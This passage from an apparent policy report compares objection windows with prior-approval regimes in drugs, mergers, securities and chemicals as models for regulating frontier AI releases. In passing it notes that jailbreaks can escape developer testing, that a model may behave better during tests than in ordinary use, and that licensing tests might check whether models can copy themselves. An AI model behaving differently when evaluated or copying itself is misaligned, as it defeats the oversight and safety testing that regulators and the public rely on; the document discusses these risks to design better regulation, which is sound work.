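The carrier transfer rule is the most reliable way to get a complete file, because the clock doesn't start without one. But companies can't predict their wait, as Pilot Fiber's 45 days show. The merger rule gives companies more certainty by starting the clock on a partial file, but the agencies may have to spend some of the 30 days finding out what is missing.

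Even a complete file may lack the most important evidence. ACS filed its final report on its 1997 and 1998 profits in September 1999, more than a year after the last of the disputed tariffs had taken effect. Nobody reading the tariffs during the 15-day windows could have known exactly how much the company would earn. Similarly, users of an AI model may discover jailbreaks that the developer's tests missed. The regulator can't catch such faults during the objection window, so it also needs the power to suspend a model after release.

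The time a reviewer needs depends on the filing. Telephone companies can use worksheets that FCC staff update with the industry each year, and the standard format makes the figures quicker to check. A frontier model's test results are far less uniform. Larkspur's reviewer needed about three weeks to find that tests were missing, so a 15-day window would have closed before the regulator knew.

The grounds for objection determine what the reviewer looks for. The FDA can stop a trial because it is too dangerous. The SEC can object only to what a company says or leaves out, so it must let a company sell a bad investment that the company has described honestly. An AI law that required only accurate reporting of test results would have the same limit. The regulator could object if a company hid evidence that its model helped people build weapons, but would have to allow the release if the company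 disclosed that evidence.

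## Prior approval

Under prior approval, silence means no, so the firm has to produce whatever evidence the regulator demands.

### How drug approval works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which the regulator makes the firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The approval of new drugs is the standard example.

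A drug company starts with animal tests. Once the 30-day window for human trials has passed, it runs Phase I trials, mostly in healthy people, to look for basic toxicity. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in people with the disease. The company then submits a new drug application, an enormous file of trial results, manufacturing data and the proposed label. FDA reviewers use it to decide whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, the agency can order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label, or take the drug off the market.

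Congress built this system over more than half a century. A 1906 law let officials act only against drugs already on sale. The 1938 law added a review before sale, but a drug could be sold if the FDA didn't refuse it in time. Amendments in 1962 ended this automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

The veto changes what companies learn about their own products. Suppose a company's first trial, on 200 patients, suggests that its drug works. If the company could sell the drug tomorrow, it would have little reason to pay for a trial on 3,000 patients that might show the opposite. It runs the larger trial because the FDA won't approve the drug without it. According to Carpenter and Ezell, firms test more under approval because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for a launch than they would set themselves. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the trials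 rather than the agency's decision.

Drug companies also make more money from new products than from old ones, and each new product needs the FDA's approval, so a company that hides bad results puts its next application at risk.

This influence weakens once the FDA has approved a drug. Companies made 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26, according to a count by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

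### Radio equipment and exchange rules

The FCC requires certification for most equipment that transmits radio signals, such as phones and Wi-Fi routers. The manufacturer has an accredited laboratory check the device's power and frequencies against fixed limits. Nobody may sell the device until a private certification body has reviewed the results and approved it on the FCC's behalf. The FCC can hand most of the work to private reviewers because its rules specify what to measure and which results pass. Nobody has yet written an equivalent set of tests and limits for the dangers of a frontier model.

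Stock exchanges need the SEC's approval for major rule changes, whereas fee changes take effect on filing. Under Section 19(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC publishes the proposal and then has 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension, to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses the last deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

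On 15 May 2023, the SEC published a proposal to list a bitcoin fund from ARK and 21Shares. The 240 days ended on 10 January 2024, and the SEC approved the fund that day, along with several similar ones.

This is a borderline case. As under prior approval, the exchange has to justify its rule and can't put it into effect while the SEC deliberates. But if the SEC doesn't decide in time, the rule counts as approved, so the procedure is legally a very long objection window.

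### How a notice for medical devices became an approval

In 1976, Congress gave the FDA power to review medical devices before sale. The riskiest new devices needed full approval, based on evidence of their own safety and effectiveness. A company whose device resembled one already on the market had an easier route under Section 510(k) of the drug law. It had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device. The FDA then checked whether the device was "substantially equivalent" to the older one. If it wasn't, the company generally needed full approval.

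On paper, this was an objection window. A company that had heard nothing after 90 days could start selling.

Since the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, a company has had to wait for the FDA to issue an order finding its device substantially equivalent before selling it. The 90 days are still in the statute, and the procedure is still called "premarket notification", but a company can no longer start selling just because the FDA hasn't responded in that time.

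Congress kept the required evidence below the level needed for full approval. The company must show, often without human trials, that its device has the same intended use as an existing one and is as safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that reviewing a notice took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for a full approval.

Lawmakers can therefore decide separately what happens if the regulator doesn't respond and how much evidence to require. An AI law could make developers wait for a decision before releasing each new frontier model, yet require only a comparison with their previous model. That would take little work, but it has a known weakness. If each device only has to match the one before it, many small differences can add up to a product quite unlike anything the regulator has tested thoroughly.

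### Carpenter and Ezell on frontier AI

Calls for an "FDA for AI" multiplied in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell ask which features drug approval depends on and whether frontier AI shares them. They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

A drug regulator approves a specific molecule, and results from thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same drug. Developers and their customers, however, keep altering AI models by fine-tuning them or connecting them to software that lets them use tools. Each alteration may change the risk, so a regulator has to decide which ones create a new product, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. This is mainly a problem for later changes, since a newly trained frontier model is clearly a new product.

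It is also less clear whom to regulate. A bank that builds a customer service product on another company's model may change the risk by adding its own safeguards. But the bank probably lacks the expertise to test the model thoroughly, and the developer may not share the information the bank would need.

Approval also assumes that tests can reveal the harm before release. Drug reviewers know from long experience to look for liver damage, for example, and can require a trial large enough to show common side effects. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, but testers can miss dangers they haven't imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, or behave better during tests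 than in ordinary use.

The risks of frontier AI are also hard to estimate. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Frontier AI may be even more uncertain, because no one has identified some of the possible harms. A drug reviewer can weigh a 1-in-10,000 chance of liver failure against the benefits of a treatment, but an AI reviewer has no such figure for the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

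This argument is weaker than it first appears, because a regulator with an objection window would know just as little about the risks. Uncertainty makes any review less accurate, but lawmakers still have to decide whether a model should go on sale when the reviewer can't reach a conclusion.

The last premise is that the regulator can stop evasion. Selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is hard, partly because insurers won't pay for it. But an AI company could train a model in secret or move to a country with weaker rules. A model can also be dangerous before release, since thieves may copy its weights, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Frontier training is easier to detect because it needs huge computing power, which data centre operators can notice. Detection will become harder if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

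From this comparison, Carpenter and Ezell derive several conditions for a workable approval system:

- The law defines which models and activities need approval.
- Developers have the staff and records to show that they comply.
- Tests measure the important risks, and regulators can verify that the developers ran them properly.
- Regulators can detect unreported development, and countries coordinate their minimum requirements.

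They judged in 2024 that these conditions might not yet exist. The biggest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce oversees AI developers.

Carpenter and Ezell propose that regulators learn from lighter rules first. Registration and reporting would show regulators who the developers are and how definitions work in practice, while incident reports and standard tests would gradually show what to measure. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since begun to collect some of this information. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the gradual approach has a serious flaw, because the worst harm could happen before regulators have learned enough, and it might be hard to recover from. Drug regulators, by contrast, had decades to improve after their early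 failures.

### The case for an "FDA for AI"

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues for controlling market entry. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that this is when companies have the strongest incentives to comply. Large technology companies can budget for fines, but they can't sell a product that a regulator keeps off the market.

AI Now values the information that approval produces at least as much as the safety check. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI Now would also require developers to show that their products do what they promise, since nobody can weigh benefits against risks without evidence of the benefits.

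However, the institute thinks the FDA's approach translates best to particular uses of AI, such as a program that reads medical scans, and doesn't recommend simply copying it for frontier models. It sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying the approach to the general-purpose models underneath, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It does not take a position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

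Others have proposed licensing the models themselves. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Sam Altman suggested a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests, such as whether they could copy themselves, and independent experts would audit the results. The same year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They pointed out that aviation, power generation and banking already require licences.

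The idea returned in 2026. In May, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order under which advanced models would have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened that position. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block models that third-party assessors find unacceptably risky. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

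### The case against

Critics' first objection to prior approval is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) uses the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The post cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are too cautious because they are blamed when an approved drug kills someone, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. The post adds that drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months.

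Supporters can reply that research and trials take up most of those 10 to 15 years, and the FDA's decision only a small part. An AI review could take only weeks if the law specified the tests and the developer had already run them. The drug example also leaves out the lives saved by caution. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer kept thalidomide off the American market while it was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Still, the reply about delay works only if regulators keep the tests short, and Carpenter and Ezell's main argument for the veto is that it makes firms test more, which takes time.

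Another objection is that approval protects incumbents. Large companies can afford lawyers and wait months for a decision, but a start-up or university laboratory may not survive the expense or the delay. AI Now accepts that regulation has hindered competition among drug companies. The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers by setting a high threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in SB 53. The exemption protects small firms only until they try to compete at the frontier, where competition matters most. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can watch them all, so a regulator might find a concentrated industry convenient.

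A related worry is that the industry could capture the regulator. Drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and AI Now warns that the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. Congress could fund an AI regulator from taxes and limit such moves, but the regulator would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers.

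Approval by one country may also achieve little if people can download similar models from another. Castro (2026) argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that American firms would bear the cost while determined attackers used foreign models with published weights. Carpenter and Ezell agree that approval needs international coordination, but they doubt that competition between countries always favours lenient rules. European drug regulators, for example, were once more lenient than the FDA but moved towards its standards over time.

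Helen Toner, interim head of a Georgetown University research centre, says in a passage that Encode reproduces that many of the most worrying risks come from the use of models inside the companies that develop them. Making release harder wouldn't reduce those risks, and would prolong the time when outsiders can't examine the models. The obvious remedy is to require approval earlier, before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares approval of training runs to the permission that some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches already need. That would address Toner's objection, but it would give officials even more power over the companies.

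### Could officials abuse the veto?

The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that an administration could extract concessions from AI companies, since they would need its approval to earn revenue from a model. The first demands might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models output.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates this fear. In February and March 2026, the administration designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record justifying those actions as "slim". The judge ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic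 fought the US government and won*.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, draws a different lesson from Anthropic's troubles, arguing that Congress should set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Congress had passed no approval law for AI, but the Commerce Department still cut off access to two of the company's models that June, using an export control letter with no clear standards behind it. Amodei had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

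A statute would be a real improvement on a secret letter because companies could enforce it in court, but they would have to be willing to sue. Castro notes that the Pentagon dispute would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. A developer whose next model is waiting for approval may prefer to give in quietly, and the dispute would then never reach a court. This objection to prior approval is the hardest to answer with better drafting.

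### Is approving a model a prior restraint on speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking or publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that requires permission to release one looks like a prior restraint.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues on two grounds that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. The first is the public's right to receive information. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The second is editorial control, because a company that chooses training data and sets a model's limits is making choices like a newspaper editor's. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida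 was not persuaded by free speech arguments and refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to extend First Amendment protection to the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and to the text that people use models to create. They think the weights probably fall outside that protection, because these numbers instruct a machine and don't communicate ideas between people.

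The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. The EFF, a digital rights group that fought those rules, says the court challenges helped establish that "code is speech" and that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on publishing source code. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it isn't binding. Since then, judges have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In 2008, a court in Arizona let a prosecution over exported nuclear reactor simulation software go ahead, despite the defendant's argument that code is speech.

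Even if a model is speech, courts may uphold an approval law. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication, as when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The government must then show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and it almost always fails. A permit system is an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if it has certain safeguards. Many of these safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them.

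| Safeguard | Drug approval | An AI law that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | Names the risks, the tests and the results that justify a refusal |
| A prompt decision | Silence keeps the drug off the market | Sets a short deadline that officials can't extend at will |
| Court review | The company can challenge a refusal | Guarantees a quick hearing |
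| Burden on the government | The company carries the burden | Makes the regulator justify a refusal |

The second and fourth safeguards conflict with the basic design of prior approval. Courts have sometimes relaxed the fourth. In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the leading opinion did not make the city go to court to defend each refusal. It still required a prompt decision and prompt court review, so an open-ended wait is harder to defend.

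Courts apply a lighter test if the rule is content-neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on what the speaker says. In 2002, the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, though officials still needed adequate standards. A check on whether a developer protects its weights from theft would probably be content-neutral. A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because it examines the content of the answers.

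If a court decides that the rule is based on content, it will apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think an approval law could pass this test if it targeted specific, severe dangers. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Weapons risks fit that precedent better than the more speculative risk of humans losing control of AI.

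A cautious legislature could avoid much of the problem by giving the regulator a short deadline and requiring it to get a court order to block a release. That would make prior approval close to the merger procedure. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were already considering a role for federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

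A notify-only rule could also be challenged in court. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment because they compel companies to speak.

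## What regulators do with objection windows

Regulators object to only a small share of the filings they receive. The American merger agencies, for example, look closely at about one in 40 reported deals and take even fewer to court. A low objection rate could mean that officials studied the other filings and were satisfied, or that they never examined them.

### How often regulators object

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals to the FTC and the Justice Department. The agencies could have sent a second request in 1,944 of these and did so in 41, or 2.1%, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Over the past ten years the share has ranged from 1.6% to 3.0%.

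The agencies decide earlier not to pursue most deals. When a deal worries either agency, the two first agree which of them will investigate it. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* counts 189 deals that reached this step in fiscal 2025. For the other 90%, the waiting period ended without a preliminary investigation.

The agencies are more likely to issue a second request for a large deal. They did so for four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, but for only four of the 542 worth less than $300 million.

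The agencies took action against 18 deals that year. They sued over five and settled five, and the companies dropped or restructured the other eight. Companies hadn't reported two of the 18 under the merger law, and the other 16 made up less than 1% of the year's filings.

The European Commission has 25 working days to complete its initial review of a merger, and the law treats the merger as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. In practice, it nearly always issues a decision. In 2025 it received 384 notifications, opened four in-depth investigations and prohibited no mergers. It cleared nine mergers on condition that the companies sell part of their business. It used a simplified procedure for 88% of its decisions.

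The longer record is similar. Between September 1990 and May 2025, the European Commission received 9,647 notifications, opened 304 in-depth investigations and prohibited 33 mergers. It attached conditions to 512 others, and companies withdrew 56 mergers during in-depth investigations. Counting only prohibitions therefore misses most of the deals that the Commission changed or stopped.

The FDA objects more often. In 2013 its drug centre put about 9% of roughly 1,400 new trial applications on hold, most often because of how the drug was manufactured. More than half of the trials on hold could go ahead within a year, so a hold usually delays a trial until the applicant fixes a problem, rather than stopping it permanently.

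More recently, Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that the FDA's drug centre had 380 holds in fiscal 2022, nearly twice the 198 in 2012. But the FDA can also put a hold on a trial that is already running, so dividing 380 by the number of new applications would overstate how often it objects during the 30-day window.

Two other European systems are useful for comparison. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026) covers the United Kingdom, where companies don't have to notify the CMA of mergers and it looks for some mergers itself. Kirkland & Ellis' *2026 EU Antitrust, FSR and FDI Update* (2026) covers EU reviews of deals in which a company has received subsidies from a foreign government.

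| Filings | Number | Closer review or objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers, fiscal 2025 | 1,944 | 41 second requests (2.1%) | 16 enforcement actions against reported deals |
| EU mergers, 2025 | 384 | 4 in-depth investigations (1.0%) | 9 cleared with conditions, none prohibited |
| EU mergers, September 1990 to May 2025 | 9,647 | 304 in-depth investigations (3.2%) | 33 prohibited (0.3%) |
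| UK mergers, 2025 | 881 considered | 39 investigated (4.4%), 4 of them in depth | 1 blocked |
| EU foreign subsidy reviews, to early 2026 | 213 | 2 in-depth reviews (0.9%) | None prohibited |
| US drug trials, 2013 | About 1,400 | About 9% put on hold | More than half of those on hold active within a year |

The FDA probably objects more because a hold, unlike a challenge to a merger, doesn't need a court case.

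Regulators that must give approval don't refuse much more often than those with objection windows, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a regulator lacks a veto. EU governments screened about 3,100 foreign investments in 2024, many of them under national laws that require approval. According to Kirkland & Ellis, they prohibited 1% of the cases they formally decided and attached conditions to 9%, and investors withdrew another 4%.

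### What a low rate can mean

An objection rate alone doesn't show whether a regulator is doing its job. A regulator that receives 100 filings and objects to two may be doing it well. Companies may have had ten worse products that they never filed because they expected an objection, or their lawyers and engineers may have found and fixed the faults before filing. But the rate could also be 2% because the regulator was neglecting its job and officials opened only 20 of the 100 files.

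When the workload of the American merger agencies rose suddenly, their second requests rose much less. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021, the number of deals that could draw a second request more than doubled, from 1,580 to 3,413, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. At the 2020 rate, the agencies would have sent about 104. The next year they sent 47, although there were still more than 3,000 such deals.

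Lack of staff probably explains at least part of the drop in the rate. The FTC announced in August 2021 that the surge in deals was straining its capacity to investigate them before the deadlines. The drop would be harmless if most of the extra deals posed no threat to competition, which is possible because credit was cheap at the time and many buyers were investment funds with no competing business.

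Another clue is how often close reviews find a problem. The agencies sent 59 second requests in fiscal 2024 and took action against 32 deals, two of which were outside the notification system, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024*. The two counts don't cover exactly the same deals, because investigations often run into the next year, but they suggest that about half of the second requests led to action. An agency with that success rate is good at choosing its targets, but it may be investigating too few deals, since the next 50 on its list could have problems too.

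In February 2025 the agencies also introduced a longer notification form that asked for more information. They expected it to raise the average preparation time from 37 hours to 105. Companies rushed to file before the change, with 213 deals reported in February and 75 in March. A&O Shearman notes that the agencies then investigated about the same share of deals as before. Either the old form had already given them enough information to find the worrying deals, or they had no spare staff to follow up on what they learned from the new one. A federal court struck the form down in February 2026, so there will be no second full year of data to compare.

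The most direct test would be for a regulator to pick 50 unopposed filings at random each year, give them the full review, and publish how many it should have stopped. Finding only one would make a low objection rate reassuring, but if there were ten, the window isn't working. Random selection matters because officials already spend their time on the filings that look worst. There are far fewer frontier models than mergers, so a regulator of frontier models might need to re-examine only a handful of filings a year.

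An audit can't measure deterrence, because it covers only what companies chose to file. Finding out what they held back requires observing what they do after the regulator stops reviewing filings.

### How companies and regulators stretch the window

The legal length of an objection window is often a poor guide to how long a difficult case takes. If the regulator still has questions near the deadline, both sides have reasons to keep talking.

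American merger law lets the buyer withdraw its notice and file again. The buyer pays no second fee if it refiles within two business days and the deal hasn't materially changed, but it can do this only once. Suppose a company files on 1 September and learns in late September that the FTC has doubts about one product. It withdraws on 1 October and refiles on 3 October, which gives the agency until 2 November. The company loses a month, but if the extra time settles the question, it avoids a second request, which can take many months and cost millions of dollars to answer.

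The company gives up its deadline voluntarily, but it knows that the agency will send the second request if its questions are still unanswered on the thirtieth day.

After a second request, the agencies usually ask for a timing agreement, in which the companies promise to wait longer than the law requires before completing the deal. The FTC's model agreement, published in 2018, sets the wait at 60 to 90 days after the companies have answered the request, instead of the 30 in the statute. The agency gets time to finish its work, and the companies get a schedule and meetings with the officials who will decide. If a company refuses, the FTC might sue early to protect its position.

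These arrangements can lengthen a review considerably. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review*, which tracks significant merger investigations, found that American investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025. The figure covers only the hardest cases, but even in those the statute gives the agencies at most two 30-day periods. The rest of the time goes to producing documents, refiling and negotiating.

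Much of the time in a European merger review passes before the official period begins. Companies send the Commission drafts of their notification and answer questions until officials consider it complete, and then file it formally. Dechert found that mergers cleared with conditions at the first stage took 11.9 months on average in 2025, although the law limits that stage to 35 working days.

Officials can also pause a review deadline. In September 2025 the European Commission paused its foreign subsidy review of ADNOC's purchase of the German chemicals maker Covestro while it waited for information from the companies. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, complained publicly. The pause lasted until 24 October and extended the review to six months, while the ordinary merger review of the same deal had taken two.

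Such extensions can be legitimate, since a regulator with six more weeks can often settle a problem it would otherwise have to take to court. But they weaken the main benefit of an objection window, which is a known release date. They also leave little public record. Akin's *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026) notes that the American agencies reported 16 enforcement actions in 2025, although in recent years they had opened more than 52 second-request investigations a year on average. Most investigations that didn't lead to enforcement ended without a public explanation, so outsiders can't tell which deals were harmless and which the agencies had run out of time to challenge.

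An AI developer would be in a weaker position than most merging companies. A merger can usually wait a few months, but a frontier model may face a stronger rival by then. A regulator that asks for two more weeks has considerable leverage over a company whose model loses value while it waits, whatever deadline the statute sets.

### Warning letters when time runs out

In July 2021 companies reported 329 deals to the American antitrust agencies, three times as many as in the same month a year earlier. On 3 August the FTC announced that it had begun sending form letters to some companies whose waiting period was about to end. It warned them that its investigation was still open and that they would go ahead at their own risk, because it might later find the deal unlawful.

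The letters changed nobody's legal rights, because the agencies could already challenge a merger after the waiting period. Previously, though, a company that heard nothing for 30 days could reasonably guess that the agencies had no serious objection. A company that got a warning letter knew that the FTC hadn't made up its mind, but not whether anyone was working on the case. Merger lawyers responded by adding contract clauses so that neither side could back out of the deal because of such a letter.

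The FTC had a fair point, since it would have been misleading to let companies think it had no concerns when it was short of staff. But a form letter takes so little effort to send that an agency could send one in every case it hasn't finished, and companies would soon learn to ignore it.

The agencies had meanwhile given up their best way of telling companies that they had no concerns, which was to end the waiting period early. An early end means that someone has looked at the deal and doesn't intend to act. In fiscal 2020 the agencies granted 861 of 1,133 requests for one. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back*. In fiscal 2023, during the suspension, they granted none of 780 requests. Companies whose deals were unopposed had to wait the full period without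 knowing whether officials had reviewed their files early or not at all.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines can also affect the quality of a decision. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to targets for its reviews. By 2008 it promised to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

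These targets are not objection windows, because a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses one. But Congress and the industry watch the figures closely, so reviewers have a strong reason to finish on time.

In a March 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter (later a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*), Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, such as withdrawals from the market or "black box" warnings, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label.

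The FDA disputed the study and pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors. According to the revised figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the FDA approved 88 drugs close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and these had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem later. Carpenter maintained that his conclusions still held.

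Fifteen per cent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so correcting a few dates or reclassifying a few warnings can change the result noticeably. This is why the argument over the data mattered so much.

Carpenter and his colleagues found fewer problems among drugs approved after the deadline than among those approved in the last weeks before it, which makes haste a plausible explanation. Reviewers might also have approved easy drugs early and left difficult ones until the last weeks. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have done at least as badly, since they were presumably the most difficult of all. The comparison still can't prove that any particular drug would have been safer with another month of review.

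Psychiatric Times reported that the three researchers wanted Congress to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines, arguing that this would keep reviews just as quick without the added danger. Their advice applies even more strongly to an objection window, because an unsure reviewer can't simply take longer than the target.

### Share offerings that took effect during a shutdown

When the US government shut down on 1 October 2025, the SEC staff who normally clear share offerings stopped work. Almost every company's filing contained a delaying amendment, so it couldn't take effect until the staff returned. A company could instead leave out the amendment and let its filing take effect after 20 days. Davis Polk's *New SEC guidance facilitates IPOs during shutdown* (2025) described this option as "little-used".

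MapLight, a Californian biotechnology company, published its filing on 19 September. On 6 October it filed an amended version without the language that delayed the offering from taking effect, and the offering took effect 20 days later without a decision from the SEC. MapLight sold its shares that month, while the government was still shut down.

Companies usually set their share price at the last moment, after talking to investors. But under the normal rules, a company that relied on the 20 days had to put a fixed price in its filing and hope the market didn't move, as MapLight did. On 9 October SEC staff issued guidance that let companies leave the price out, according to Skadden (2025). IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* describes how others then followed with deliberately wide price ranges. They included Public Policy, a Washington lobbying business, which filed an amended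 statement on 21 October, 11 days after its first.

The SEC thus made it easier for companies to proceed without review. The risk was limited because the laws against securities fraud apply no matter how a filing takes effect, as Ropes & Gray (2025) pointed out.

Staff had read MapLight's filing. *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* (2025) infers from the timing that they probably had few comments left when the shutdown began. The episode therefore shows that a forgotten default can come back into force, but not that unreviewed offerings are safe.

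The shutdown lasted 43 days. Under an AI law with a 30-day objection window, a developer that filed on the first day could have released its model before any official returned to work. The legislature could prevent this by including one sentence that pauses the window whenever the regulator is closed.

### What happened when small mergers no longer needed notice

In 2001 the United States raised the threshold for reporting a merger from $15 million to $50 million. Deals between the two figures no longer required notice or a waiting period, although anticompetitive mergers of any size remained illegal. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the change to test whether these requirements had been deterring companies from anticompetitive mergers.

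He used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. In an invented example, each group has 100 mergers between competitors every year before 2001, and afterwards the exempt group has 150 a year and the other has 110. The economy may have produced ten extra mergers in both groups, so subtracting ten from the exempt group's increase of 50 leaves 40 attributable to the exemption. This works only if the number of mergers would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

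Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among these deals, and he attributed effectively all of the increase to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

The result is the best evidence that a low objection rate can hide a good deal of deterrence. The agencies had been challenging only a few small mergers each year, but once companies no longer had to report these mergers, they went ahead with some that they apparently would not have risked before.

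But a rise in mergers doesn't prove that customers were worse off, as Stapp (2019) argued in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* soon after the study appeared. Small competitors may merge to save money, and some may have put off a harmless deal just to avoid the paperwork and the fee.

Wollmann's later work on dialysis clinics, which treat people with kidney failure, partly answers him. Large chains bought many clinics in deals too small to report. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how these deals almost entirely escaped enforcement, reduced local competition and lowered the quality of care, while the agencies policed reported deals effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits, at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis suits such a rule unusually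 well because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it, so other industries may show smaller gains.

The 2001 change also exempted deals below the threshold from both notifying the agencies and waiting while they read the file, so its effects don't show how much of the deterrence came from each requirement. Wollmann's result therefore supports an objection window over no filing at all, but has little bearing on whether notice alone would have deterred nearly as much.

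Deterrence also depends on the company recognizing the harm it might cause. A chain that buys its only local rival understands why the FTC might object. But an AI developer may wrongly believe that its model is safe, and then the prospect of an objection won't make it hold the model back. That prospect may still lead it to test more thoroughly before filing, but merger data can't measure that separate effect.

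### What happened when silence no longer let chemicals through

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could start production. In 2016, the Lautenberg Act replaced this objection window with a requirement that the EPA make a finding on the risks of every new chemical before anyone manufactures it.

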